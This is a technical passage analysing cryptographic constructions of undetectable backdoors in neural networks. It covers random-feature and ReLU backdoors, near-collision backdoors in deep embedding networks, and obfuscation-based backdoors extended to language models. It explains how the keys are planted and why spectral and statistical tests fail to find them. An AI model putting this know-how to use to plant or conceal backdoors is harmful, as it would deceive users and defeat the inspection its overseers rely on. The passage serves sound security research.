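The evidence that CLWE is hard comes from lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Its shortest non-zero vector is easy to find in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient way even to estimate that vector's length to within a polynomial factor. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating this length, and for a related problem of finding many short vectors, in every lattice. Post-quantum cryptography depends on similar assumptions. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, note that later work by Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others gave a simpler proof of hardness that needs no quantum step.

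Detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as distinguishing pancake vectors from Gaussian ones. Suppose a tester could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone with $m$ vectors of unknown origin could use them as a first layer, draw the phases, train the output weights on the client's data, and give the result to the tester. The classifier would be honest if the vectors were Gaussian and backdoored if they were pancakes, so the tester could identify where the vectors came from. None of these steps requires the key, and the argument works for every efficient method of training the output weights, including methods designed to certify robustness.

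The hardness depends on $p$, the number of coordinates that the key changes, not on the full input size $d$. This does not affect the theorem as $d$ grows, because $p$ is a fixed power of $d$. At any particular size, though, a key that changes fewer coordinates has a weaker guarantee. With $d=10{,}000$ and $c=4$, the proof relies on a CLWE problem in only ten dimensions.

### Why spectral tests fail

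Spectral tests check whether a set of vectors varies too much or too little in some direction. A tester might hope to detect the pancakes this way, since the weights are so regular along $u$.

But their variance along $u$ is almost exactly 1, as it is for honest weights, because the slices are close enough together to follow the Gaussian curve like the bars of a fine histogram. A Fourier calculation shows that the difference shrinks quickly as the key gets longer. For perfectly thin slices, a key of length 0.5 would raise the variance along $u$ by about 14%, and a key of length 1 would raise it by two parts in ten million. For a key that changes ten coordinates and has length $2\sqrt{10}$, the increase is below $10^{-300}$.

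Averages of other low powers of the weights are just as uninformative. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier results on closely related distributions, which show that the large class of methods using only estimated averages would need more than polynomial effort. They take this as evidence that spectral methods and low-degree polynomials fail too. The reduction from CLWE shows that every efficient method fails if the lattice assumption holds.

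Anyone who has the key $s$ can check for the backdoor by averaging $\cos(2\pi\langle g_i,s\rangle)$ over all features. The average is close to −1 in the backdoored network and close to 0 in an honest one. A tester without the key could run the same check on candidate keys, but it works only for candidates within a few tenths of a unit of $s$, and the number of candidates to try grows exponentially with $p$. This search would succeed with unlimited computing power and enough features, so the guarantee of undetectability is computational, not statistical.

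### A weaker version with ReLUs

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a construction for a ReLU network. The honest network averages $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ over $m$ Gaussian weight vectors and outputs $+1$ if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is the only trained parameter.

The dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $I+\theta vv^{\mathsf T}$, where the key $v$ is a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries. The weights have variance $1+\theta$ along $v$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Finding such a high-variance direction, or spike, is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

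The key holder activates the backdoor by adding $\lambda v$ to an input. For an ordinary input of length 1, the inner products have standard deviation about 1, and the average ReLU output is about 0.40. Adding $\lambda v$ raises the standard deviation to about $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)}$. With $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=2$ this is 3, so the average rises to 1.20 and passes a threshold of 1. The backdoor can only change the classifier's output from $-1$ to $+1$.

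Goldwasser and colleagues base the security of this version on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a random graph has $n$ nodes, each pair connected with probability ½, and someone may have added a clique, a group of $k$ nodes that are all connected to each other. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether a clique was added when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Other researchers had shown that detecting certain sparse spikes is at least as hard.

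"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls the ReLU backdoor white-box undetectable, but its guarantee is weaker than that of the cosine version. Under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect the clique, but a tester can still gain a small advantage by counting edges. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, a clique of 20 adds about 95 edges on average to a total with a standard deviation of about 3,500, which gives the tester an advantage of about 1%. For a clique of $k$ nodes in a graph of $n$, the advantage scales like $k^2/n$. It shrinks as the graph grows if $k$ stays well below $\sqrt n$, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

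A similar test works on the network itself. The spike adds about $m\theta$ to the sum of the squares of all the first-layer weights, which normally varies by about $\sqrt{2md}$. If $m=d$ and $\theta$ is small, a tester who computes this sum gains an advantage of about $0.28\,\theta$. The advantage therefore tends to zero only if the trainer makes $\theta$ smaller as the network grows, but Goldwasser and colleagues also allow a constant $\theta$.

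Making $\theta$ negligible would make the key useless. Someone without the key can add $\lambda$ to any single coordinate and raise the standard deviation to about $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, and the key improves on this by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+\theta}$. Any $\theta$ large enough to give the key holder a noticeable benefit also gives a tester a non-negligible advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues mention later work that applies sparse PCA to pretrained image classifiers, where the honest model is different.

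### The role of gradient descent

These proofs rely on a first layer that is drawn from a known random distribution and stays fixed during training. They do not rely on gradient descent, so the client may train the output weights of the cosine network by that or any other efficient method.

The known distribution is needed for undetectability, because the proof compares the tampered weights with honest Gaussian ones. The frozen layer is needed for the key to work. If the honest algorithm trained the whole network from Gaussian weights, a dishonest trainer could run the same algorithm from pancake weights, and the reduction would still show that no efficient test could tell the results apart. But the updates might move the inner products $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ away from half-integers, and then adding the key would no longer flip the cosines.

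Fairly small updates could do this. Shifting $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ by a quarter-turn is enough to destroy the relation between a cosine's values before and after the backdoor is activated. For an input with 10,000 coordinates and a key of length 20, changing each weight vector in a random direction by little more than 1% of its length would typically cause such a shift. Gradient updates are not random, so they could do more damage or less.

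Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent on all the weights. Their majority-vote trick makes any network immune to further training, but it does not help here, because anyone who reads the weights would see three identical copies of the network. A client who retrained only the output layer on trusted data would still have a backdoored classifier, because adding the key changes the sign of every feature, whatever the output weights are.

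### The 2026 implementation

Collins and colleagues programmed the cosine construction with standard Python libraries, showing that it does not need specialised cryptographic software. Their main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that changes ten of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

At first the key flipped only 86.9% of predictions. Collins and colleagues traced the failures to the constant $b$, which controls how close the inner products are to half-integers. Their program had set $b=1$, the smallest value that met its other requirements, which made the error bound $\sqrt m/p^{\,b}$ about 3.5. (They use $p$, the number of changed coordinates, in place of $d$.) With $b=3$ the bound fell to about 0.03, and the key flipped at least 99.8% of predictions. Across ten combinations of input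 size, key size and number of features, the rate was then between 99.9% and 100%.

They ran six statistical tests on the models. Three were on the first-layer weights, for example checking whether the entries followed a Gaussian distribution and whether the matrix had unusual singular values. The other three compared the outputs of backdoored and clean classifiers. None of the six tests showed a significant difference for either value of $b$.

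These tests provide little evidence about undetectability. The theory already predicts that such generic tests will fail, and Collins and colleagues did not try to recover the key, which is the attack that CLWE is supposed to make hard. They tried to check the tests' sensitivity by comparing two clean classifiers, and again found no difference. This shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but measuring sensitivity would have required a model with a known flaw.

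Collins and colleagues also varied the proportion of coordinates that the key changes, from 8% to 50%, because they expected denser keys to be easier to detect. They found no trend, but this does not rule out the theoretical danger of using too small a key, since the guarantee in the 2022 proof gets stronger as the key covers more coordinates. Their largest key covered 40 coordinates, and they stress that nobody has shown problems of this size to be hard. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further training, or whether a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers could find it.

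### What the key is worth

Because the backdoor is replicable, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can work out the key and, if they also have the weights, prove that the backdoor exists. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use might show up in a stored log of inputs, since the same offset would recur in otherwise unrelated entries.

The cosine construction is also the one in which, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can change a label with a smaller move than the key holder makes. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no proof, but the similarity formula for random features makes it plausible. Moving an input a distance of 1 in any direction multiplies the similarity by $e^{-2\pi^2}$, or about three parts in a billion. The new features are then practically unrelated to the old ones, and the new label is close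 to a coin toss. Someone who can query the classifier could try a few moves of length 1 until the label changes, while a key that changes 100 coordinates has length 20.

When Collins and colleagues tested their implementation with a random fake key in place of the real one, 48.9% of predictions flipped. They take this as proof that the backdoor responds only to the right key. But it also means that a person without the key could expect to flip a given prediction after about two random attempts. The real key is more reliable because the same vector works on nearly every input, and its holder does not have to query the classifier first.

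The distance of about $\sqrt d$ that Goldwasser and colleagues give for natural adversarial examples does not contradict this. It is a general upper bound on how far a typical input lies from the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and a classifier built from rapidly varying cosines can have adversarial examples much closer. Because the cosines vary so rapidly, the classifier can learn something only if most inputs have neighbours within a few tenths of a unit. A key of length 20 would therefore move an activated input far from the ordinary data.

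### Where the two labels matter

The proof of undetectability doesn't use the labels, so it would work equally well for a network with several numerical outputs on top of the same random first layer. Binary classification matters only for activating the backdoor. Adding the key to the input changes the sum $f(x)$ to approximately $-f(x)$, and the last step of the formula, taking the sign, then gives the opposite label.

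Even a small change to the decision rule can break this step. Suppose the bank approves a loan only when the score exceeds 0.3. An applicant with a score of −0.1 would get 0.1 after activation, and the bank would still refuse the loan. The ReLU version needs a threshold for the average to cross, but that threshold need not be zero, because the key raises the average instead of reversing its sign.

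With more than two classes, the key holder cannot choose the result. Activation negates every score, so the class that had the lowest score wins. For example, if a classifier gives three classes the scores 2, 0.5 and −1, activation changes them to −2, −0.5 and 1, and the third class wins. A model that predicts a number would return the negative of its usual answer. This falls short of what Goldwasser and colleagues require of a regression backdoor, because the attacker must be able to push the output close to either end of its range.

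If the outputs form an embedding, adding the key reverses the whole vector, so the attacker cannot steer it towards, for example, the embedding of a chosen image. Adding the key twice shifts every phase by a whole number of turns. Each cosine then returns almost to its original value, and the distinct inputs $x$ and $x+2s$ receive nearly the same embedding. Bogdanov and colleagues use near-collisions of this kind, obtained from a different first layer, to build their backdoor for deep networks.

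## Proof for deep networks that output embeddings

The random-feature proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a theorem for networks of any depth, in a paper that also appeared at ICML. Their backdoor makes different inputs produce nearly identical outputs (near-collisions) instead of flipping labels, so the theorem suits networks that output embeddings.

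### Which networks the theorem covers

The networks have the form $F(x)=g(Ax)$, where $A$ is the $m \times n$ matrix of first-layer weights and $g$ is the rest of the network. They must meet three conditions.

The honest trainer must draw every entry of the first layer's matrix $A$ independently from a standard Gaussian distribution and never update it. The layer must also compress its input. The ratio $m/n$ of outputs to inputs must tend to zero as $n$ grows, but $m$ must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$.

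The rest of the network must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some positive numbers $\ell$ and $L$, every pair of vectors $u,v$ must satisfy

$$\ell\,\|u-v\|\;\le\;\|g(u)-g(v)\|\;\le\;L\,\|u-v\|.$$

The lower limit rules out ordinary ReLU units, which map all negative numbers to zero. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer maps some different vectors to the same output. Leaky ReLUs satisfy the limit because they multiply negative numbers by a small slope, often 0.01.

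Finally, the inputs must be lists of whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$, where $B$ is at most a fixed power of $n$. Eight-bit pixel values qualify. Without this restriction, the key would give its holder no advantage, because a compressing matrix sends some non-zero vectors exactly to zero and anyone can find one by linear algebra. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* why the inputs must be both whole numbers and limited in size. If fractions were allowed, one could scale such a vector down to meet any size limit, and without a size limit, one could scale it up until rounding hardly mattered.

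### Colliding pairs and the strength of a backdoor

The definition of the backdoor uses two limits, $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, on the distance between the outputs of a colliding pair. For every whole-number input $x$, the key holder can produce another input $x'$ that collides with it at distance $\delta_0$, and the largest entry of $x'$ is at most 1 more than that of $x$. Someone without the key, even with all the weights, has only a negligible chance of efficiently finding even one pair that collides at distance $\delta_1$.

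Bogdanov and colleagues call the ratio $\delta_1/\delta_0$ the strength of the backdoor and consider the backdoor meaningful only if the strength exceeds 1. A strength of 1,000 means the key holder's pairs are a thousand times closer than any pair an outsider can be expected to find.

### Planting the key

The key $z$ is a vector of $n$ random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The dishonest trainer picks $z$ first and then draws each row of $A$ from the Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors almost perpendicular to $z$. Every entry of $Az$ is then at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size for a tiny $\kappa$, whereas a sign vector chosen independently of $A$ would give entries of about $\sqrt n$. Activating the backdoor on an input $x$ means adding $z$ to it. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$ and the entries of $Az$ are small, the output of the first layer barely changes.

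An honest first layer has such vectors too, but nobody knows what they are. There are $2^n$ lists of signs, and each passes the test in all $m$ rows with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$, so the expected number of passing lists is about $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$. This number stays above 1 until $\kappa$ falls to roughly $2^{-n/m}$. The trainer sets $\kappa$ near this value.

The planted matrices do not exactly follow the honest distribution, because a matrix with more passing lists is more likely to be drawn. If $N(A)$ is the number of passing lists for $A$, planting multiplies the honest probability of $A$ by $N(A)$ divided by its average. Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely under honest training, with 90 and 110 passing lists. Planting would produce them with probabilities 45% and 55%, so the total variation distance would be 0.05. To prove undetectability, it is therefore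 enough to show that $N(A)$ is rarely far from its average.

Bogdanov and colleagues show this by counting pairs of passing lists. If two lists passed or failed independently, the average of $N^2$ would equal the square of the average of $N$. But two random lists usually agree in slightly more or slightly fewer than half of their positions, and this small overlap makes it a little likelier that both pass. For a typical pair, the effect is a factor of about $1+\tfrac{m}{2n}$. Pairs of nearly identical lists have a much larger effect, but there are too few of them to matter. The full calculation gives

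$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\le 1+O\!\left(\frac mn\log\frac nm+e^{-\Omega(m)}\right),$$

and the total variation distance is at most of the order of the square root of the term in brackets. Training the later layers cannot increase it, because the trainer computes them from $A$ in the same way in both cases.

### Why an outsider cannot find a collision

Suppose an efficient algorithm finds two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that collide at distance $\delta_1$. Their difference $r=x_1-x_2$ is a non-zero integer vector, and the lower bound on distances gives $\|Ar\|\le\delta_1/\ell$. The algorithm has therefore found a small integer vector that $A$ maps close to zero.

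Such a vector would solve Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem behind the random-feature backdoor. In the 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues treat the columns of $A$ as the Gaussian vectors of a CLWE problem and collect its $n$ numbers in a list $b$. In the structured case, where $b=s^{\mathsf T}A+e$ modulo 1 with secret vector $s$ and errors $e$,

$$\langle b,r\rangle = s^{\mathsf T}(Ar)+\langle e,r\rangle \pmod 1 .$$

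Both terms on the right are small, so $\langle b,r\rangle$ lies close to a whole number. If $b$ is random, $\langle b,r\rangle$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers. It therefore lies within ¼ of a whole number almost always in the structured case, but only half the time in the random case. The argument requires the entries of $r$ to be whole numbers. Reduction modulo 1 subtracts an unknown whole number from each entry of $b$, which might not change $\langle b,r\rangle$ by a whole number if $r$ contained fractions.

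Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, had reached a similar result directly from lattices. They take any lattice and draw Gaussian points spread so widely that shifting them back into a single cell of the lattice leaves them almost uniformly distributed there. The coordinates of these points form a random matrix. An integer combination of its columns that is close to zero gives a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones. An algorithm that succeeds on random matrices would therefore also find shorter vectors in the hardest lattices.

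These results apply to honest matrices, but the outsider has a planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore bound the Rényi divergence between the two distributions. This measure gives more weight to rare cases than total variation distance, which can be small even if an algorithm succeeds on 1% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. With this bound, an algorithm that succeeds with probability $p$ on planted matrices must succeed with probability at least about $p^2$ on honest ones, which the lattice assumption rules out unless $p$ is negligible.

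### The bounds, with numbers

For any constant $\varepsilon>0$, the two distances and the strength are

$$\delta_0=O\!\left(\frac{L\sqrt{mn}}{2^{n/m}}\right),\qquad \delta_1=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ell}{m^{\varepsilon}}\right),\qquad \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ell}{L}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

Both distances are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$ in the published theorem, but its supporting lemmas yield the values above. The strength is the same with either set of values.

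In a network with $d$ layers of leaky ReLUs with slope $\alpha$, the ratio $\ell/L$ is at least $\alpha^d/c^{\,d-1}$, where $c$ is the largest condition number of the later weight matrices. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least it stretches any vector. Bogdanov and colleagues choose $m=\sqrt n$, $d=n^{1/4}$, a slope of at least 0.01 and condition numbers up to $2^{n^{1/5}}$, and conclude that the strength is $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$.

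For an input with 10,000 coordinates, this means 100 first-layer outputs, ten layers and condition numbers up to about 79. If the slope is 0.01, the matrices are perfectly conditioned ($c=1$), $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and the hidden constant is 1, the strength is about 1.3 million. The factor $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. The ten leaky layers reduce this by a factor of $10^{20}$, and the denominator reduces it by another factor of $10^4$.

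This figure falls quickly as the matrices become less well conditioned. It is about 2,500 at $c=2$ and drops below 1 above $c\approx4.8$, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point. At $c=79$, the maximum permitted, it is about $10^{-11}$. The theorem gives a guarantee for every permitted $c$ only when inputs have more than about 75,000 coordinates.

Undetectability is also weaker at this size than the asymptotic statement suggests. The sum-of-squares test gives a tester an advantage of about 3%, because planting lowers the average sum by 100 from 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Putting numbers into the proof gives an upper limit of about 10% on the total variation distance if the trainer accepts $\kappa\approx2^{-90}$, which reduces the strength from 1.3 million to about 1,200. A client who buys one model can do little with an advantage between 3% and 10%. Unlike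 a cryptographically negligible advantage, however, this one builds up across models. Someone who collected 200 models from the same supplier, each with its own planted first layer, could add up all the sums and expect a shift of one standard deviation.

The formula also leaves out numerical precision. The proof allows each weight as many digits as necessary, but a standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. Rounding to that precision would leave $\kappa$ near $10^{-8}$ instead of $10^{-27}$, and with ten leaky layers the proven strength would be far below 1. The guarantee for outsiders depends on a lattice problem in about $m$ dimensions, and 100 dimensions is small for lattice cryptography.

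The formulas are based on the worst case for shrinkage, in which every leaky layer shrinks a difference by its full factor of 100. A real network would shrink most differences much less.

### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The frozen first layer reduced the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. The later layers kept or increased the width, and a penalty during training pushed their matrices towards preserving distances. A linear classifier on top of the embeddings was about 89% accurate on test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the restrictions still allow a network to learn something useful.

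Adding the key changes each pixel by only one grey level out of 256, too little to see. To make the change visible, the researchers made the images greyer, so that no pixel would leave the valid range, and then added a multiple of the key. Greying the images lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The embeddings of an original image and its altered version could be orders of magnitude closer together than those of other images in the same class.

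This network lies outside the range of the theorem. The input is only about three times as large as the output of the first layer, so $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, and even an honest first layer would shrink some lists of signs roughly tenfold. An honest layer would almost certainly not have a key that works much better than that, and a tester with unlimited time could search for one. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan also leave open whether their hardness result extends to matrices whose two dimensions grow in proportion.

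A separate test ran four algorithms without the key to search for colliding inputs to a single planted layer. With $n=100$ and $m$ equal to 10, 20 or 30, the best result from the three numerical methods was 200 to 400 million times larger than what the key achieved. The fourth algorithm, LLL, is a standard method for finding short lattice vectors and recovers the key if $\kappa$ is too small. With $n$ up to 50 and $m$ about a third of $n$, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$.

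These experiments used a far smaller $\kappa$ than the statistical guarantee allows. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only inefficient tests could reveal such keys, but they have no proof. Even if they are right, testers would still have a small advantage, because the sum-of-squares test works for every small $\kappa$. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that each row of a planted matrix passed a standard test for Gaussian numbers. This is weak evidence, since the irregularity is in how the whole matrix acts on one unknown vector.

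### Why self-supervised encoders are included

In the formal construction, training is any efficient randomised procedure that takes $A$ and returns a function $g$ within the distance limits. The definition does not mention labels, a loss function or a dataset. The theorem should therefore cover a self-supervised encoder of this form, whether it learned by matching two crops of the same photograph or by filling in missing parts. This inference from the definitions is worth checking against each of their three requirements.

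Undetectability requires the trainer to run the same pretraining whether the first layer is honest or planted, on data that do not depend on the key. Nothing in pretraining prevents this. The key holder's collisions depend only on $Az$ being small and on the upper limit $L$, so the pretraining objective does not affect them. The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions involves training, because the reduction has to train a network using the matrix it receives. Pretraining must therefore be efficient, and the reduction must have access to suitable data, both of which are reasonable assumptions even for a large dataset. The inference holds as long as pretraining always produces an encoder within the distance limits.

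Those limits conflict with the aim of many self-supervised methods. An encoder trained to match two crops of a photograph should give very different arrays of pixels nearly the same embedding, but the lower limit keeps the embeddings apart. With ten leaky layers, $\ell$ can in principle be small enough to let the embeddings be very close, but reducing $\ell$ also reduces the proven strength.

An encoder's customers inherit part of the backdoor, because any model they build on the embeddings will normally treat $x$ and $x+z$ alike, even if they train it on clean data. The difficulty of finding matching inputs without the key applies only to embeddings, since anyone can find different inputs with the same final label. For example, two pictures of different shoes may both get the label "shoe".

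For the same reason, the theorem does not cover an entire ordinary classifier. The last layer of a ten-class model reduces a long vector to ten scores, which violates the lower distance limit. A reinforcement-learning policy that scores only a few actions would normally violate it too.

### What the key holder cannot do

The backdoor lets the key holder create different inputs with the same embedding, but it does not let them choose that embedding. Activating a picture of a shirt produces a different input with the same embedding. The key holder cannot use the backdoor to give that input the embedding of a shoe or of a particular person's face.

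The key is also a random pattern, so adding a large multiple of it to a picture covers the picture with visible noise and does not turn it into a different, meaningful picture, though the embedding does not change much. An attacker might prefer a key equal to the difference between two chosen photographs, but the proof requires a key drawn uniformly from all lists of signs. With such a photograph-based key, a tester who guessed the two photographs could compare their embeddings and find the collision.

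An attacker who holds the key could still exploit a system that uses embeddings as fingerprints. If an archive stores each image's embedding to show later that nobody has changed the image, the attacker could replace an image with a heavily degraded version that matches the stored embedding. As with the random-feature backdoor, anyone who obtains both versions can replicate this backdoor.

### How far ordinary encoders are from the conditions

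Most encoders train their first layer. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, a random shift of 1% in each first-layer weight would raise the entries of $Az$ from nearly zero to about 1. An unrelated list of signs gives entries of about 100, so the key would still work to some extent, but it would no longer beat the bound proved for outsiders.

Some self-supervised encoders freeze a random first layer. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) recommends this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and begin by applying the same matrix to each patch. Freezing that matrix made training more stable and raised accuracy by up to 1.7 percentage points. But the standard matrix turns the 768 numbers in a patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels into 768 other numbers. It doesn't compress the patch, so the theorem does not apply. Freezing also doesn't always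 help. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), it lowered accuracy, and changes to the optimiser solved the stability problem instead.

The distance condition is harder to meet. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports an attempt to train language models with a proven upper limit on stretching, the counterpart of $L$. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an unrestricted baseline required raising the limit to $10^{264}$. The model's real stretching may be far smaller, but the backdoor theorem requires a proven limit. With $L/\ell$ at $10^{264}$, the factor $2^{n/m}$ could compensate only if the first layer compressed its input about 880-fold. A transformer would also have to satisfy the lower limit on stretching,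 which that work did not try to enforce.

### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also see a legitimate use for the construction: proving who trained a model. A developer plants a key before releasing the model. If someone else later claims the model, the developer presents $z$, and anyone with the weights can check that $Az$ is almost zero. Under the lattice assumption, someone with only the released weights could not have found such a vector.

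Revealing the key would work only once, because anyone who saw it could then make the same claim. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by convincing a judge that the developer knows a suitable $z$ without revealing it. The evidence would still concern only the first layer, so the original owner's key would also work on a different network that another developer had built on the same matrix. A thief could also erase most of the evidence by adding random noise of about 1% to the first-layer weights.

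## Proofs for language models and other generative models

The theorem for embedding networks applies only to networks with a frozen first layer that compresses its input. Language models and image generators do not normally have such a layer. Kalavasis and colleagues do not require one. Their supplier may train the network in any way, but even an honest supplier must then obfuscate it before delivery. They prove their main theorem for classifiers and extend it to language models.

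The extension needs a new definition of activation, because a text generator has no single label to flip. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over replies, and the user sees one sample from it. An honest model could produce almost any sentence with some tiny probability, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose a second model, $\hat f$, and the delivered model behaves like $\hat f$ instead of the honest model $f$ on activated prompts.

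How easily a reader can detect an activated reply depends on the choice of $\hat f$. If the reader knows both models' distributions for a prompt, their advantage in telling from one reply which model produced it is at most the total variation distance between the distributions. If $\hat f$ differs from $f$ only in recommending a certain bank in 55% of replies instead of 50%, the advantage is at most 5%, and the reader would need hundreds of replies to be confident. The theorem also allows an $\hat f$ that reveals passwords, which a reader could recognize from a single reply.

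### What obfuscation guarantees

An obfuscated program computes the same function as the original and should run at a similar speed. Ideally, it would be a "virtual black box", meaning that nobody could learn more from its code than from running it. Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs cannot be obfuscated this well. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

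iO is defined for Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates that operate on bits. The obfuscator is secure if, for any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish $iO(C_0)$ from $iO(C_1)$. For example, "$a$ and ($b$ or $c$)" computes the same function as "($a$ and $b$) or ($a$ and $c$)". If the programmer pads the shorter circuit with idle gates until the sizes match, the obfuscated version does not reveal which of the two formulas it came from.

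This definition applies only to pairs of circuits that give the same output on every input. Kalavasis and colleagues rely on a 2021 result by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, who showed how to build iO from more established cryptographic assumptions.

### From network to circuit and back

The honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest supplier does the same but adds a hidden check before obfuscating the circuit.

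The conversion into a circuit rounds each input coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, to $k$ bits. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the network's output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input coordinate. Rounding therefore changes the output by at most $L/2^k$, which is about 0.0001 for $L=100$ and $k=20$.

To add the check, the dishonest supplier divides the input bits into high-order bits $x_C$, which carry the real content, and low-order bits, which hold a string $s$ and a digital signature $\sigma$. The check also uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, a function that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The supplier picks a secret seed $s^*$, stores $y=G(s^*)$ in the circuit, and builds

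$$\tilde C(x_C,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x_C)&\text{if }G(s)=y\text{ and Verify}(\mathsf{vk},x_C,\sigma)\text{ accepts,}\\ C(x_C)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the honest circuit and $\hat C$ is whatever the attacker wants to run instead. For a classifier, $\hat C$ can output a constant. The backdoor key consists of the seed $s^*$ and the signing key. To activate an input, the key holder signs its high-order bits and writes the seed and the signature into its low-order bits.

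A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature together take up 640 bits. A loan application with five numerical fields would have to supply 128 low-order bits per field, but a standard double-precision number has only 53 bits of precision in total. An image with thousands of colour values has enough room.

Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a ReLU network requires many copies of the circuit. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, but a bit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at certain values, so the network may compute the bit incorrectly near those values. The converted network therefore runs the circuit on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of an input with $n$ coordinates and outputs the median result. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, it needs 6,145 copies of the circuit.

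The lemma behind this step assumes that nearby inputs give nearby outputs. A backdoored circuit violates this assumption by design, since changing one bit of the signature switches the output back to normal. The theorem still holds because an activated input is an exact $k$-bit number. The shifts are too small to change its first $k$ bits, so all copies except possibly the unshifted one extract the seed and signature correctly.

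### Why no efficient test finds the check

The proof introduces a third circuit, $C_r$, which is never delivered. It is identical to $\tilde C$, except that it stores a truly random $2\lambda$-bit string $r$ in place of $y$.

A tester who could distinguish the obfuscated $\tilde C$ from the obfuscated $C_r$ could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, by storing a string of unknown origin in the circuit, obfuscating the result and testing it. The generator's security rules out such a tester.

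The obfuscated $C_r$ is also indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest circuit. There are $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of length $2\lambda$, but only $2^\lambda$ seeds, so the generator can produce $r$ with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. For $\lambda=128$, this is about $3\times10^{-39}$. In every other case no seed passes the check, $C_r$ gives the same output as $C$ on every input, and the definition of iO applies. Adding the two steps gives

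$$\bigl|\Pr[A(iO(C))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(\tilde C))=1]\bigr|\le \epsilon_{iO}+2^{-\lambda}+\epsilon_G,$$

where $\epsilon_{iO}$ and $\epsilon_G$ are the negligible advantages that the obfuscator and the generator allow. The conversion back into a network is the same efficient procedure in both cases, so it cannot help the tester.

A signature check alone would not be enough for this argument. Valid signatures exist for any genuine verification key, so the circuit would differ from $C$ on some inputs and the iO guarantee would not apply. Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a hard puzzle cannot replace the generator. If the circuit contained one fixed puzzle, a tester with the solution built in would find the backdoor immediately, even if no efficient algorithm could solve all such puzzles.

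The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Without it, anyone who saw one activated input could copy the seed into others. Forging signatures would be just as hard if the supplier delivered the circuit without obfuscation, because the circuit contains only the verification key. Kalavasis and colleagues, however, write that obfuscation is essential here too, because otherwise an inspector could read the secret signing key.

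### The warning from 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation to make a backdoor both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, but warned that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are too weak for this. The definition of iO covers only circuits that compute the same function, and a backdoored circuit differs from an honest one on inputs that activate the backdoor.

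Using $C_r$ as an intermediate step overcomes this difficulty, because iO then only has to hide the difference between two circuits that compute the same function. Honest suppliers must obfuscate too, so the original question about natural training algorithms remains open.

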